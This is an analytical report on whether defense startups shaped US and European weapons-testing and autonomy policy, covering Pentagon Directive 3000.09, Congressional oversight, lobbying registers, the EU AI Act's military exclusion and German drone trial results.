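No defense startup is known to have asked for a smaller testing office in a request, testimony or lobbying report. The lack of a lobbying report means little, because companies don't have to state their positions in one. MIT Technology Review reported in June 2025 that Anduril did not answer when asked whether it supported the cuts. Its silence isn't evidence of support, since companies often avoid commenting on a customer's internal decisions.

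In public, however, Palantir asked for more trained government testers, and Anduril's chief executive asked for contests between real products. The Pentagon could have granted both requests without cutting anyone from the testing office. None of Shyam Sankar's 18 theses on defense reform calls for less weapons testing.

The startups and their investors did ask for speed, and they lose money when a test delays a sale. The cuts therefore match their interests, but they also match those of every other contractor with a weapon on the oversight list. Since the list centers on the most expensive weapons, the prime contractors probably had more to gain at first than the startups. Startups can also benefit from a strong testing office, because a critical report on a prime contractor's weapon gives Congress a reason to consider alternatives.

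Hegseth also had his own reasons. He was cutting civilian staff across the Pentagon in 2025, and later that year he said he wanted to accept more risk in purchasing. The startups may have helped make that view respectable in Washington, as some of their critics believe. Showing that they caused the cuts would require a private proposal from a company, or an official who says a company persuaded Hegseth.

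### The AI principles and the vendor guidelines

The Pentagon also has general principles for AI, and people from the technology industry did help to write those. The Defense Innovation Board, which had many members from industry, drafted them in 2019 under Eric Schmidt. The defense secretary adopted five principles in February 2020:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for what AI does.
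- **Equitable:** the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and design.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and officials test it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can shut a system down if it behaves in ways they didn't intend.

The board's role is a clear case of access producing a visible result, but the principles restrict suppliers more than they help them. They are also vague enough that a company could endorse them without giving up much. The Pentagon didn't specify how much bias is too much, for example, or how often a reliable system may be wrong. The reliability principle is more demanding in requiring that systems have well-defined uses, which officials would struggle to name for a general chatbot that three million people can use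 for almost any task.

The Defense Innovation Unit tried to put the principles into practice with guidelines and worksheets for its vendors. In 2022 it found that vendors had left out basic details. A worksheet is only useful if someone can reject a bad answer. A young company may not have the information, or may not want to give it to a customer before a sale.

The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what the unit asks of its vendors. It may still be using them, and no company is known to have requested the removal. The five principles have survived better, at least for weapons, because the Pentagon wrote them into Directive 3000.09 in 2023.

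### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Under the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon's classification as autonomous depends on whether a person or the weapon itself selects the targets. The quality of the software doesn't matter, so even a simple weapon can count as autonomous.

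- A **semi-autonomous weapon** attacks only the targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets by itself, and steer itself to the one the operator chooses.
- An **autonomous weapon**, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon** also selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and stop an attack.

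An operator may select a group of targets rather than a single target, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the Pentagon hasn't made clear how narrow the group must be. This is partly wrong, because the 2023 definition excludes groups as broad as a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank. But the definition doesn't settle one case in the article, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether an operator has still selected their targets.

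Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. For the first approval, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Among other things, they check that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and that attacks stay within limits of time and place. They also check that the plan accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that the testing plans are adequate. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials review the test results, the training of operators, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers must review the weapon both times.

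The Pentagon exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior reviews. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend a base, vehicle or ship against a sudden attack, as long as they target objects such as incoming missiles and not people. The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every attack. People often believe otherwise on both points. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, described human approval in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) as a requirement "that doesn't even exist". Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official claimed that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is true of semi-autonomous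 weapons, but the directive exists largely to govern the approval of weapons that can operate without an operator in the loop.

### How startups' products fit the rules

Whether a weapon needs senior review can depend on how the Pentagon intends to use it. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, with a person supervising. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Used that way, an Altius would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, even if its software were capable of more autonomy.

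This is a sensible way to regulate software, since nearly any modern drone could become autonomous with an update. It also means a military could own thousands of drones with a dormant ability to select their own targets. Commanders need approval to use such a drone autonomously, but operators will have a strong reason to want that ability when an enemy jams the radio link, as Russia has done to American drones in Ukraine.

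The directive seems to give startups one advantage, possibly unintentional. A weapon needs both senior reviews if the Pentagon develops it and then fields it. Anduril develops many of its products with its own money, so it could offer the Pentagon a finished weapon that needs only the review before fielding. Officials would then have no chance to influence the basic design before the weapon was built, and refusing approval would mean rejecting an existing product.

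"Fielding" also has a narrow meaning that excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a company can let soldiers try an autonomous weapon in an exercise before the second review. Such trials help find faults early, but they can build support for a weapon among the troops before senior officials have judged its safety.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

A comparison with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) shows that the Pentagon tightened some rules and loosened others.

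| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| AI principles | None yet | All five apply |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Urgent waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |
| Aim of testing | To "ensure" that a weapon works as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
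| Tests of new operating states after initial operational testing | Required for each one | As the testing office directs |

Some of these changes matter less than they appear to. Another paragraph of the 2023 directive still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, so the deputy secretary probably can't use the urgent waiver to avoid them. "Sufficient confidence" is also a more realistic goal than "ensure", because no amount of testing can guarantee that a weapon will work.

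The last change in the table has become more important since 2025. An operating state describes what a system is doing at a given time, and a software update can create new states. In 2012 the Pentagon required tests of every new state. Now the testing office directs those tests, so it can concentrate on the changes that matter if it has enough staff to identify them. Startups update their software constantly, and the office would have to keep up with them after losing half its staff. Even without the office's direction, the services must check that updates haven't weakened critical safety features.

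When the new version came out, Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change". Experts interviewed a few weeks later by Breaking Defense (2023) thought it made approval easier by clarifying the process. Both descriptions are fair. Clearer rules especially help a small company without a staff of former Pentagon officials, but the clarity comes from flow charts and definitions rather than lower standards. No startup is known to have shaped the 2023 text.

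The Pentagon has said so little about the senior reviews that it is hard to judge how well they work. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, no weapon was known to have gone through the process as of 2019. In January 2023 a Pentagon official would not say whether any had done so since.

### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. No revised version appears to have been published by early December, and none of the main startups seems to have said publicly what it wants from the revision.

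The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision. The first version stood for just over ten years with only minor changes, and AI has improved too quickly for that to be a good precedent. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI would be out of date within six months. Annual reviews would also give companies a regular opportunity to ask for looser rules.

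Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the 90-day deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident so that an ally would stop hosting American forces. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also asked whether the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, and he requested answers by June 26.

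Horowitz was less worried about the revision. He expected the military to insist on reliable weapons because commanders don't want to use weapons they can't trust. He and Nguyen wrote in their assessment that the update had been expected before the memorandum and could make the directive easier for the public to understand. The drone trials partly support his view, since sailors and an Army official had openly criticized Anduril's products. But the soldiers who would object to an unreliable weapon often learn about its faults only after it arrives.

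The definition of a weapon is probably the part of the revision that matters most to software companies. The directive covers AI systems only if they are weapon systems, and a program that tells commands what to attack may not count as one. CSIS thinks the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security raises a similar question about what Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step military tasks.

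NOTUS describes a mistaken U.S. strike on a girls' school early in the war with Iran. The school was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The NOTUS report doesn't establish that AI chose the school. But the error occurred before launch, and testing the missile alone would not reveal it, because a missile that hits the building its operator selected has worked as designed.

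If the Pentagon adopted a definition as broad as CSIS's, products such as Palantir's Maven Smart System and Scale's planning agents could fall under the directive's testing rules. Both companies would then have a strong reason to lobby on the wording, because a narrow definition would suit them better commercially. That interest alone wouldn't show that they had asked for one.

Anduril will have a formal role in discussions of future warfare. On September 30, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of the technologies the military will need, with Palmer Luckey, Elon Musk and former House speaker Newt Gingrich as co-directors. He also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would both buy and operate drones. He hopes to establish it by October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary legislation. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the head of the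 Defense Innovation Unit will help prepare the command. Luckey's position gives him access to the people who set policy on autonomy, but Project Meridian has no announced role in revising the directive.

The command could get faults fixed faster by putting engineers and operators together. It would also need outside testers, because an organization that buys drones, uses them and wants the project to succeed has the same conflict of interest the services had before 1983.

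### Congress and the demand for more oversight

Congress has been adding reporting requirements for autonomous weapons while the Pentagon has been cutting staff. Under the defense act for fiscal 2024, the defense secretary must tell the defense committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09 and why it was made. The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act, which also granted many of the startups' requests on purchasing, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver it issues under the directive.

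These laws should allow members of Congress to get information about the senior reviews that the Pentagon wouldn't give Human Rights Watch. The public may still learn little if the reports are classified. It is also unclear whether the rule on waivers covers decisions by the Barrier Removal Board.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, which it finished on June 10. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would make the senior reviews a legal requirement, so the Pentagon could no longer drop them by rewriting its own policy. Operators would need a way to intervene or take manual control of autonomous systems, and the systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. According to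 NOTUS, the Pentagon would also have to report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress.

A collection of incidents would help most if the Pentagon also recorded hours of use, which would show how often failures like those in the drone trials occur.

The committee wanted oversight of autonomous weapons, but it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems more than three months before Hegseth announced his. Its Republican majority accepted oversight language that came mostly from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. This suggests that a company could argue in Washington for rapid adoption without having to oppose testing.

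The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but with fewer specific rules. Congress had not agreed on a final act by early December, so the Senate's rules may not become law.

Even if they do, the testing office may not be able to carry them out. The Senate committee would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

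## Defense startups and policy in Europe

European companies lobby, hire former officials and rely on investors much as American ones do, but each government requires different disclosures. German law, for example, makes lobbyists publish their main position papers, so anyone can read the paper in which a German startup asked its government for less testing of weapons. None of the American startups is publicly known to have made that request.

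### The companies and their investors

Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021, makes AI software for weapons and the HX-2, a loitering munition. This type of drone flies over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself by hitting it. Chambers' *Taylor Wessing advises General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Accel* lists the backers of a €600 million funding round for Helsing, led by Prima Materia, the investment firm of Spotify founder Daniel Ek. The other backers include General Catalyst, which also owns part of Anduril, and the Swedish arms maker Saab.

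Quantum Systems, based near Munich, makes reconnaissance drones that Ukraine has used since 2022. Its investors include the London venture firm Balderton, Airbus's venture arm and Peter Thiel. Its chief executive, Florian Seibel, also founded Stark, a Berlin company that makes attack drones, and Thiel has invested in that company too. Tekever, a Portuguese company with large operations in Britain, makes surveillance drones. Its investors include the NATO Innovation Fund, which a group of allied governments owns, so some governments are both owners and possible customers.

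Palantir sells software to Britain's Ministry of Defence and to several German state police forces. Most opposition to the police contracts has come from civil society groups, one of which has gone to court to challenge the use of the software in Bavaria, according to The Left Berlin's *Palantir is hungry—Germany is on the menu*.

### What companies must disclose

Germany has required lobbyists to register since 2022. A later bill (Bundestag, 2023) extended the rules to contacts with heads of unit in ministries and made lobbyists name the bills they want to influence. American rules don't cover contacts with most officials at that level. But the German register doesn't list individual meetings.

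The table draws on the 2026 Lobbyregister entries *Helsing Germany GmbH*, *SKD SE* (Stark's legal name), *ARX Robotics GmbH*, *Quantum-Systems GmbH*, *Palantir Technologies GmbH* and *Anduril Industries UK Ltd*. ARX makes ground robots.

| Company | Spending in 2025 | Full-time posts | Bill named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing | €520,001–530,000 | 2.3 | None |
| Stark | €310,001–320,000 | 3.0 | Military purchasing bill |
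| ARX Robotics | €190,001–200,000 | 2.6 | Military purchasing bill |
| Quantum Systems | €150,001–160,000 | 1.0 | None |
| Palantir | €30,001–40,000 | 0.2 | None |
| Anduril | €0 | 0 | None |

Palantir's German spending was less than 1 percent of the $6.0 million it reported in the United States that year. Anduril registered only in June 2026, to talk to members of parliament about supplying the military. Helsing's spending has more than tripled since 2022, when it declared €150,001 to €160,000, according to Lobbyregister's *Helsing* (2023).

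Helsing did not name a bill in 2025, although parliament was debating one on military purchasing. It may leave specific requests to trade associations. All the companies in the table except Anduril belong to Bitkom, the German digital industry's association. In *Innovation kann nur gemeinsam gelingen* (2025), Bitkom asked the government to spend at least €1 billion a year on defense startups and disruptive technology, rising to at least 1 percent of the defense budget. Based on Bitkom's forecast for 2029, that would be about €1.5 billion.

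Stark's entry also lists its lobbyists and their recent government jobs. Johannes Arlt was a member of parliament until March 2025, and another lobbyist worked for the defense ministry until April 2024. These hires are good evidence of access, but the entry does not identify the people they met.

The EU's lobbying register includes meetings with senior Commission officials. But registration isn't legally required and sanctions are weak, according to Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a training guide for journalists. Lobbyists still have a reason to register, since senior Commission officials are supposed to meet only those who have. LobbyFacts' *Anduril Industries* lists spending of €9,999 for 2019 and no high-level Commission meetings, though the figures are too old to show much about Anduril today. Airbus spent at least €1.75 million in 2023 and had 335 Commission meetings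 from 2014 to 2025, according to a table published by Dataharvest (2025).

Britain's lobbying register is much narrower. It covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients, but not a company's own staff. Nobody has to report what they spend on lobbying. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings, usually with only a few words on what was discussed.

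### Britain's partnership with Palantir

In 2024 Britain's new Labour government asked three people to lead a Strategic Defence Review: George Robertson, a former NATO secretary general; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a former White House adviser on Russia. In June 2025 they recommended spending at least 10 percent of the equipment budget on new technologies and building a "digital targeting web" to link sensors and weapons by 2027. The government accepted all their recommendations.

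On September 18, Defence Secretary John Healey signed a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military planning and targeting. According to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, create up to 350 jobs and make the country its European headquarters for defense. Because the promise is for "up to" £1.5 billion, Palantir could invest far less without breaking it.

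Palantir had access to the top of government. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had visited its Washington office in February with his ambassador, Peter Mandelson. Palantir was also a client of Global Counsel, a lobbying firm Mandelson cofounded. The partnership also matched the review's plans for targeting. But the government had its own reasons to sign that week. The deal was part of a package of American investment announced during President Trump's state visit, according to The Independent's *US firm’s £1.5bn investment a major boost to UK defence sector*.

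At 1:39 p.m. on December 17, the ministry announced in *UK5* (2025) that it planned to award Palantir the main contract, a £240.6 million follow-on agreement, without competition. Fourteen minutes later, it published the award notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025). An award notice normally comes before signature, so rivals may still have had time to object, but they could hardly have prepared an alternative.

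The agreement continued licenses for software the ministry already used in live operations. Replacing it would have been risky and slow, which could explain the award even if Palantir had never lobbied anyone. The partnership may have affected the contract's size, but the public notices can't show that.

Anduril also has access to the government in Britain. A treasury minister and a defence minister visited its British arm in July 2026, and it is one of four companies selected for a project to build drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft, according to openDemocracy's *Anduril*. In 2025, when the ministry was promoting Anduril as an "Anglo-American" company, a government briefing note put its British staff at only about 40.

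### Faster purchasing in the EU

On June 17, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Defence Readiness Omnibus, a package of changes to rules on military purchasing, permits and arms transfers. One change would double the contract value above which EU tender rules apply to goods and services, according to the law firm CMS's *Simplified procurement rules for defence and security procurement* (2026). In November the Council, which represents national governments, asked for still more flexibility, with fewer conditions on a fast procedure for urgent needs, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Defence industry*.

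The Council and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on the purchasing rules in June 2026. It allows occasional joint purchases, more flexible framework agreements and small contract changes with less procedure, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Simplification*. It also creates two licenses that make it easier to move defense products between EU countries. The package lets the EU's defense research fund pay for testing in Ukraine, EUbusiness reports, which could help companies find faults that peacetime testing would miss. The Good Lobby, a transparency group, warned in *The EU Defence Omnibus is now law* (2026) that the deal could weaken democratic oversight of arms transfers. Despite that title, the Council and Parliament still had to adopt the deal formally.

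The Commission said the measures "directly address industry calls" for faster and less burdensome rules, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU agrees to accelerate defence industrial base ramp-up and simplify defence procurement*. The Commission thus acknowledged that the measures match industry's requests, but "industry" could mean anyone from Airbus to a new drone company. Euronews (2025) counted 197 meetings between defense lobbyists and members of the Parliament in a year, up from 78 in the previous five years. Among the companies it lists, Airbus had six meetings, the missile maker MBDA five and the shipbuilder Fincantieri four, and none of them is a startup.

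Higher thresholds should help startups, whose first orders are often small. The transfer licenses will probably do more for companies such as Airbus and MBDA, which build one product in several countries. Since governments asked for more flexibility than the Commission had offered, industry can't have been alone in pushing for the deal.

The Council left the question of whether to give preference to European products for a later revision of the purchasing rules. This question is the most likely to divide European companies from American ones.

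EU research grants give companies a less obvious way to shape rules. In 2023 Helsing received almost €4 million for its part in a project to develop common standards for air combat systems, according to Lobbyregister's *Helsing* (2024). The project also examines questions raised by the use of AI. Even without lobbying, companies that help write a technical standard can influence what later suppliers have to build.

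### Why the AI Act excludes military AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others it classifies as high-risk. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. This exemption depends on the system's purpose, so if a company sells the same image-recognition program to an army and a police force, the act still covers the police force's use unless it is purely for national security.

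The legislative record suggests that this exclusion came from the Commission and national governments. The Commission had already left military AI out of its plans in a white paper of February 2020, before Helsing existed. Its draft law of April 2021 excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In December 2022 the Council widened the exclusion to cover national security. The Parliament's 2023 version excluded only military uses, but the final act largely follows the Council's.

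The governments had a legal argument for the exclusion. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and defense policy has its own rules, under which governments normally decide unanimously. Lawmakers also wrote in the act's preamble that international law was the more appropriate framework for military AI. The successive drafts can't rule out that larger arms makers lobbied privately for the exclusion. But even if every company had wanted the Commission to regulate national armies, it would have had trouble doing so through a law on the EU's internal market.

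The EU AI Act's exclusion of military AI leaves testing to national rules, so a German drone maker that wants lighter approval requirements has to persuade the German government rather than the EU.

### The Russian threat and a request for self-approval

European advocates of faster purchasing usually cite Russia rather than a race with China. In a draft *Reformplan für das Beschaffungswesen der Bundeswehr bis 2029* (2025), Germany's conservative parliamentary group, the CDU/CSU, wrote that Russia might be able to challenge NATO with conventional forces in five to eight years. German planners commonly treat 2029 as the year by which the Bundeswehr, the German military, must be able to deter an attack.

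The Russian threat should make it easier to say which tests are worth the time, because it comes with a deadline and a known enemy. In an open-ended race, every month of delay counts as a loss. With a 2029 deadline, a six-month test that ends in 2027 may do little harm, while one that starts in late 2028 could finish too late. Russia's jamming equipment is also known, so testers have a concrete standard.

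German industry has mostly used the deadline to argue for fewer checks. Hans Christoph Atzpodien, then head of the German arms makers' association, told parliament that requiring new approval for small upgrades was incompatible with the 2029 goal. In *Stellungnahme*, he suggested giving industry a greater role in certifying hardware and software.

Stark made a more specific request in *Innovationsfreundliche Beschaffung*, a two-page paper from August 2025. It proposed that government inspectors regularly audit manufacturers. Manufacturers that passed could approve their own new software and hardware for use without technical checks by the Bundeswehr. Stark also asked the state to accept liability for defects after updates, and to protect officials who approve weapons from personal liability for negligence, possibly even gross negligence.

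Stark softened the proposal in November. In *Stellungnahme STARK zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, Stark's chief executive, Uwe Horstmann (2025), left out the transfer of liability for defective updates. He now wanted manufacturers to approve changes within a framework agreed in advance, with a list of changes they could not make. He still asked for protection for officials, arguing that fear of liability leads them to test the same thing repeatedly.

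The request responds to a real problem, because Russian jamming changes quickly and a drone that waits months for approval of a software fix may be useless when soldiers need it. Civil aviation regulators already let approved manufacturers certify some minor changes themselves. But the US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, and flight-control software then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A small change to a weapon's code can also alter what it attacks, so someone independent of the manufacturer needs to decide which changes are minor.

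Stark may not have written the proposal. Another registered organization had sent officials a nearly identical paper, *Innovationsfreundliche Beschaffung*, on July 2, eight weeks before Stark did (Lobbyregister, 2025). Neither paper can have caused the provisions for startups in the ministry's first draft of the purchasing bill, because that draft is dated June 25. These provisions included innovation partnerships and tenders that describe a need instead of a design. *Upgrading more quickly* (Table.Media, 2025) reported that the governing parties, the Greens and the arms industry already largely agreed on the bill.

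Europeans also worry about depending on American suppliers. The campaign group Campact has lobbied to keep software such as Palantir's out of German security agencies, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderung des Entwurfs eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026). Horstmann suggested that tenders could require more than half of a weapon's development to take place in Germany, which would favor Stark over Anduril. This would give Germany more control over the engineers and the code, but would not affect whether the weapon works.

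### German drone contracts and their trials

Germany began with a sensible plan. In April 2025 the Bundeswehr announced contracts for a first batch of loitering munitions. Troops would try them, and commanders would use the results to decide whether to buy more or look elsewhere, according to Janes. In Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, a Helsing representative said the military kept the schedule short by giving these tests priority over others. That delays other projects, but it is a better way to speed up testing than skipping part of it.

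In October, Stark's Virtus drones missed every target in trials with British forces in Kenya and German forces near Munster. In Germany, one veered off course and its battery caught fire, according to a Financial Times report summarized by The Jerusalem Post. Days later, DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025) reported that Germany still planned to give Stark, Helsing and the large contractor Rheinmetall about €300 million each.

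The Bundeswehr tested again in December. General Carsten Breuer, Germany's top soldier, said Helsing's and Stark's drones had hit their targets more than 90 percent of the time, which he considered enough to start buying, according to DroneXL (2025). Rheinmetall lost its place for the time being because it couldn't produce a working demonstrator, DroneXL (2026) reported. So the tests did affect the decision, to the established company's disadvantage. Stark may have fixed its drone in two months, or the second test may have been easier.

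On February 25, 2026, the German parliament's budget committee approved €536 million for the startups Stark and Helsing, with options worth billions more. According to AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026), some critics objected to Peter Thiel's investment in Stark.

Helsing's results were also less consistent than the December figure suggests. A Ukrainian document sent to the German defense ministry recorded hits in only five of 14 HX-2 missions, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. Most failures had technical causes, such as unstable video, rather than Russian air defenses. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* cites an internal German military presentation from November 2025 that also described drones that failed to take off and lacked promised AI features. Helsing disputed the report that Ukraine had paused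 orders and told DW that early results from its frontline tests were "encouraging".

The HX-2 did much better in a US Army exercise in Lithuania in 2026, hitting in 15 of 17 flights under jamming, according to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*. The table compares these results with a leaked figure from October 2025. UNITED24 Media places the 17 hits in the leaked figure at Munster, but the Financial Times counted only five there. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true hit rates consistent with the result if the flights were alike and independent.

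| HX-2 results | Hits | Hit rate | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked figure, October 2025 | 17 of 17 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 5 of 14 | 36% | 13–65% |
| Lithuania, 2026 | 15 of 17 | 88% | 64–99% |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between Ukraine and the other two. Helsing may have improved the drone between the Ukrainian missions and the Lithuanian exercise, but that wouldn't explain the perfect score in October 2025. The simpler explanation is that hitting targets is harder in war than in a trial. If so, the 90 percent hit rate on which Germany based its purchase is a poor guide to how often the drones would hit in a war with Russia, which is what Germany is buying them for.
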